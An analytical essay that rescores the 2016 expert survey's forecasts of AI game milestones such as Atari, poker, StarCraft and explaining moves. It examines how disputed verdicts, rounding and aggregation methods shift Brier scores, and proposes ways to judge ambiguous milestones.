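Levermore used the answers from the half of respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities. He allowed labs one year to build something once it was feasible. Writing in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, he looked up each forecast at 5.5 years and counted a milestone as feasible by then if a lab had publicly met it by the time he wrote. If 5.5 years fell between two of the given points, he rounded down, so a milestone with a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten counted as 10%. He rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. This produced 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one, for poker, of 90%.

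*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) first reported that ten of the 32 milestones had been met and that the experts' Brier score was 0.19. Two days later, Levermore revised the score to 0.21. The number of milestones met stayed at ten because he now counted StarCraft as unmet and the explanation milestone as met, as he explained in replies below the copy that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

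The StarCraft verdict could not have changed the score, because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The explanation forecast was 10%, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81. This raises the average over 32 milestones by 0.025, from 0.1875 to 0.2125, which match Levermore's two figures when rounded to two decimal places.

He concluded that the experts had done fairly well. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. A tougher comparison is a forecast that gives every milestone a 31% chance, the share that were met (ten of 32), which scores 0.215. The experts beat that by 0.027 under the first set of verdicts but by only 0.002 under the second, because of one verdict on a vaguely worded question.

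The respondents had some idea of the order in which the milestones would be reached. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, still clearly worse than the 0.21 for the unshuffled forecasts.

Levermore was uncertain about the verdicts and gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 milestones met. Changing the verdict on a milestone forecast at 10% moves the overall Brier score by 0.025. If all the changed verdicts were on such milestones, his interval would correspond to scores from 0.14 to 0.34, so the experts could have been good forecasters or worse than people who answer 50% to everything.

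### The eight games rescored

With only eight milestones, each verdict matters four times as much as it would with 32. The table uses Levermore's rounded forecasts and shows the effect of changing the three verdicts that matter most.

| Milestone | Forecast at 5.5 years | Levermore's verdicts | Explanation unmet | Explanation and all Atari met, poker unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10% | Unmet, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
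| StarCraft II | 50% | Unmet, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Random game | 10% | Unmet, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Angry Birds | 50% | Unmet, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All Atari games | 10% | Unmet, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Atari in 20 minutes | 50% | Unmet, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Explanation | 10% | Met, 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Poker | 90% | Met, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | **0.20** | **0.10** | **0.40** |

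The forecasts are the same in all three columns, but a score of 0.10 would mean the researchers were impressive forecasters of games, while 0.40 would mean they did much worse than if they had given every milestone a 50% chance.

The forecasts also depend on how they are read between the given points. Levermore thought that rounding down was unfair to the experts, but it helped them on the game milestones. Respondents gave Angry Birds a 50% chance after four years and 90% after six, so a straight line between those points gives 80% at 5.5 years. Rounding down lowered this failed forecast from 80% to 50%, which reduced the penalty for the miss. Using straight lines for all eight milestones raises the average score under Levermore's verdicts from 0.20 to 0.26.

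The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. For all Atari games, the plain median gives a 50% chance by 2026. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' whole probability distributions and got 8.8 years, or early 2025. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, took the median of the curves' parameters, and got late 2033. If DeepMind's Agent57 met the milestone in March 2020, it was six years early by the plain median, five by Grace and colleagues' method, and more than thirteen by Zhang and colleagues' method.

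### Explaining the moves

Levermore changed his verdict on explanations after a reader, apparently the writer Scott Alexander, commented on the post. He had not expected ChatGPT to explain chess moves. He played Scrabble with it and found that it explained its moves well. He then asked it to imagine watching Agent57 play *Montezuma's Revenge* for ten seconds, and it clearly described what the program might be doing and why. He wrote that he was "just about convinced" it could do this for all games.

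This is weak evidence for a milestone that covers any computer game machines can play well. In the second test, ChatGPT made up both the moves and the reasons for them, so there was no play to explain. Grace and colleagues also labelled the milestone "Explain Own Actions in Games", which suggests that the program should explain its own choices, but ChatGPT was talking about a different program that it had never observed.

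The milestone's full wording is easier to satisfy than its label suggests. It doesn't specify which program must give the explanation, and the explanation only has to *feel* complete to a layman, so a fluent but made-up one might pass. Alexander, who published his own grading of the list in 2023, also counted the milestone as met.

"Unmet" still seems the better verdict for early 2023. Somebody could have tested the milestone by showing laymen explanations of real play from a varied set of games, and one game of Scrabble falls well short of that. The version Zhang and colleagues used in 2019 avoids the difficulty because it has a clear test, whether novices improve.

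### All Atari games

Levermore counted this milestone as unmet, while Zhang and colleagues counted it as met by Agent57. Shortly after DeepMind announced the result, Grace (2020) examined the milestone's wording in *Atari early* and judged it more likely than not that the task had become feasible.

The human scores for at least 49 of Agent57's 57 games apparently came from a professional tester, as the question required. Grace found no "game-specific knowledge" in the program, though she noted that the phrase is ambiguous. She had more trouble with the word "all", because Atari released hundreds of games. But the researchers who set up the benchmark picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 games that met a few practical conditions, so success on those 50 is evidence about the rest.

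Success on the tested games doesn't prove that Agent57 could have handled the rest. If five of the 123 games had been beyond it, a random choice of 50 would have missed all five about 7% of the time. Researchers had also spent years developing methods on these particular games, which may have made the others relatively harder. The word "feasible" supports counting the milestone as met, because a top lab would have had most of a year to deal with a few difficult games. Respondents probably had the standard benchmark in mind anyway.

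Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also marked the milestone as unmet, but he described it as beating "the best human Atari players". Agent57 had not done that, since its scores were still far below the world records. The standard in the survey was professional testers, which is much lower, so "met" is the stronger verdict on the original wording. Scoring the milestone as met rather than unmet worsens the experts' score on it by 0.80, because they had given it only a 10% chance.

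### The World Series of Poker

All three of Alexander's judges for the poker milestone agreed that Pluribus had met it in 2019. Levermore also counted it as met, as did Zhang and colleagues. Grace was less sure, because Pluribus had beaten elite professionals, including the 2000 World Series of Poker main event winner Chris Ferguson, but only at Texas hold'em. The World Series also includes games such as Omaha and seven-card stud, and Grace didn't know whether they would be difficult for a program that had mastered hold'em.

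Another objection is that Pluribus never played a tournament, where players who lose all their chips are out and the forced bets keep rising. Someone who reads the milestone literally can reasonably mark it unmet.

But "well enough to win" makes more sense as the standard of play of the people who do win. It can't mean that the program would be the favourite, because in a tournament with 8,000 entrants, even a player five times as likely to win as the average entrant would win about once in 1,600 attempts. Pluribus had just beaten one of those winners, and a top lab could probably have adapted it to tournaments within a year, so "met" is the better verdict.

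Counting Atari and poker as met and explanations as unmet gives an average of 0.20, the same score as Levermore's verdicts, although the two sets disagree about two of the eight milestones. Counting all three as met gives 0.30, and counting all three as unmet gives 0.20. The average reaches 0.40 only if a judge counts Atari and explanations as met but poker as unmet, which is an odd combination, though each of those verdicts has a defender.

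### The repeat surveys

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a new group of researchers about the same 32 milestones, and 738 replied. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept the old definition of "feasible" and every milestone from 2016, including any they thought AI had already reached.

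Alexander compared the dates by which respondents to the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave each milestone an even chance of being met. The dates for all eight game milestones had moved later, by amounts ranging from one year for all Atari games to eight years for poker. The 2022 respondents expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Alexander took this and similar answers as a sign that the experts had failed to predict things that had already happened.

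For poker, respondents may have shared Grace's doubts or thought that a program had to enter the tournament. Such explanations work less well for the other milestones. The judges also thought that AI had learned to write simple sorting programs and group unfamiliar images in 2021, but the 2022 respondents gave 2025 for both. A strict reading that would explain all three answers is hard to find, so ignorance of recent results, or confusion at seeing old achievements on the list, probably contributed.

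Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later. Of the 18 that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared with 2016, however, 15 were still later than in the first survey. Each milestone drew around 250 answers in 2023, so small samples are no longer much of a problem. Including old milestones could even have helped with scoring if the form had offered "already feasible" as an answer, because the survey would then have collected hundreds of expert verdicts along with the forecasts.

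### The ten-year forecasts

The other half of the 2016 sample gave probabilities that milestones would be reached within ten years, so those forecasts came due in mid-2026. Levermore's method gives labs another year to demonstrate what they could already do at that point, so the final scoring would have to wait until mid-2027.

The latest published verdicts on all eight milestones seem to be Levermore's and Alexander's from 2023, and they agree on every milestone. Since then, the evidence has changed most for the random new game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on most levels of the unfamiliar puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. But those games are small and don't advance until the player acts, while the milestone covers a randomly chosen game, "including difficult ones". Language models are also far better than they were in 2022, which makes the explanation milestone easier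 to accept, although someone would still have to test the explanations on laymen.

Angry Birds may now be the strangest of the eight. It also lets the player take time to aim, so a model that can finish *Portal* with pauses could presumably learn to play it. In early 2023 Levermore considered four neglected milestones: Angry Birds, Atari in 20 minutes, Go with limited practice, and folding laundry. Levermore guessed that if the top labs had tried a year earlier, there was a 40 to 50% chance they would have achieved two of the four by then. If Angry Birds was feasible by mid-2026, the 90% forecast scores 0.01. If the judge requires a public win over the best players and finds none, the forecast scores 0.81.

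Finally, the judgment on StarCraft also affects the ten-year score. Levermore was unsure whether "the best human players" meant professionals, whom AlphaStar had beaten, or the very best player, and settled on the very best player. One reader objected that a version without speed limits could surely have won, and that a lab could have trained another network to convert the screen image into the information AlphaStar needed. That is a serious argument when the test is whether the milestone was "feasible". Zhang and colleagues agreed that AlphaStar had not beaten the very best, but wrote that it used video input, which conflicts with other accounts of its interface. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the milestone was met and 0.49 if it wasn't.

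The two halves of the sample can be scored against each other at ten years, using the same rounding for the half that gave years. One extreme case keeps the 2023 verdicts, so only poker and explanations count as met. The opposite extreme assumes that a top lab could by now do everything on the list.

| Who gave the forecasts | Only poker and explanation met | All eight feasible |
|---|---|---|
| The half asked for probabilities at ten years | 0.30 | 0.33 |
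| The half asked for years | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two halves at random, so neither should contain better forecasters. But which half looks much better depends on the verdicts. Someone could use this table to argue from the survey that researchers are too optimistic about games, or that they are too cautious.

### Handling disputed verdicts

The most transparent remedy is to score every defensible reading and publish the range. Levermore did this for one milestone outside games, writing an essay for a high-school history class. A reader thought AI had already met it, so Levermore recalculated the experts' score on that assumption in the comments on Rethink Priorities' LessWrong copy of the post. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.21. For the eight games, the score ranges from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the three disputed verdicts.

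The cost is that a range often can't answer the question that prompted the scoring. If one forecaster's range is 0.10 to 0.40 and another's is 0.15 to 0.30, nobody can say who did better without going back to the verdicts. A judge can get a single number by giving each reading a weight. If *w* is the weight on "met" and *p* the forecast, the score becomes

*w*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *w*)*p*²

If both readings of each of the three disputed milestones get equal weight, the average score across the eight games is 0.25, the same as answering 50% to every question. But the choice of weights is a judgment made after the outcomes were known.

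Another way to get a single score is to leave out the ambiguous milestones, which are explanations, all Atari games and poker. The remaining five score a respectable 0.15, but this score mainly rewards pessimism because Levermore judged all five to be unmet. A forecaster who had said in 2016 that AI would never achieve any of them would get a perfect score of 0. The exclusions remove both milestones that Levermore counted as met and the one that Agent57 probably met.

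People argue about whether AI has met a milestone mainly when it has nearly met it or just met it. Excluding ambiguous milestones is therefore likely to remove successes more often than clear failures. Deciding which questions are ambiguous before anyone knows the outcomes would reduce this bias, but people usually notice an ambiguity only when a result exposes it. In 2016, for example, no one had reason to ask whether a chatbot's account of an imaginary game counted as an explanation.

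Independent judges can decide the verdicts without discarding anything. They should work from the original wording, not from a summary like "the best human Atari players", and they shouldn't see the forecasts, since a judge who knows that a verdict will worsen the experts' score by 0.80 may hesitate to give it. Forecasters are poorly placed to judge their own predictions. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the matter "a bit more ambiguous".

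Judging the milestones properly takes considerable work, because thirty-two milestones in translation, robotics, music and games need several kinds of expert, and each verdict takes some research. Judges can also easily lose their independence. Levermore changed two verdicts in response to one reader's comments, and another reviewer deferred to him on a milestone about sorting lists, where Levermore admitted that nobody had really challenged his reasoning. Levermore and Alexander had probably already influenced each other by the time they published matching verdicts on all eight games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

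If three judges work independently and each has an 80% chance of judging a result correctly, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. This helps when the dispute is about facts, such as whether AlphaStar worked from video. It helps much less with "well enough to win the World Series of Poker", which may never have had one correct reading, because a vote can only show what most people take the phrase to mean. A split vote on such a phrase is worth publishing with the verdict because it gives readers a rough weight for each reading.
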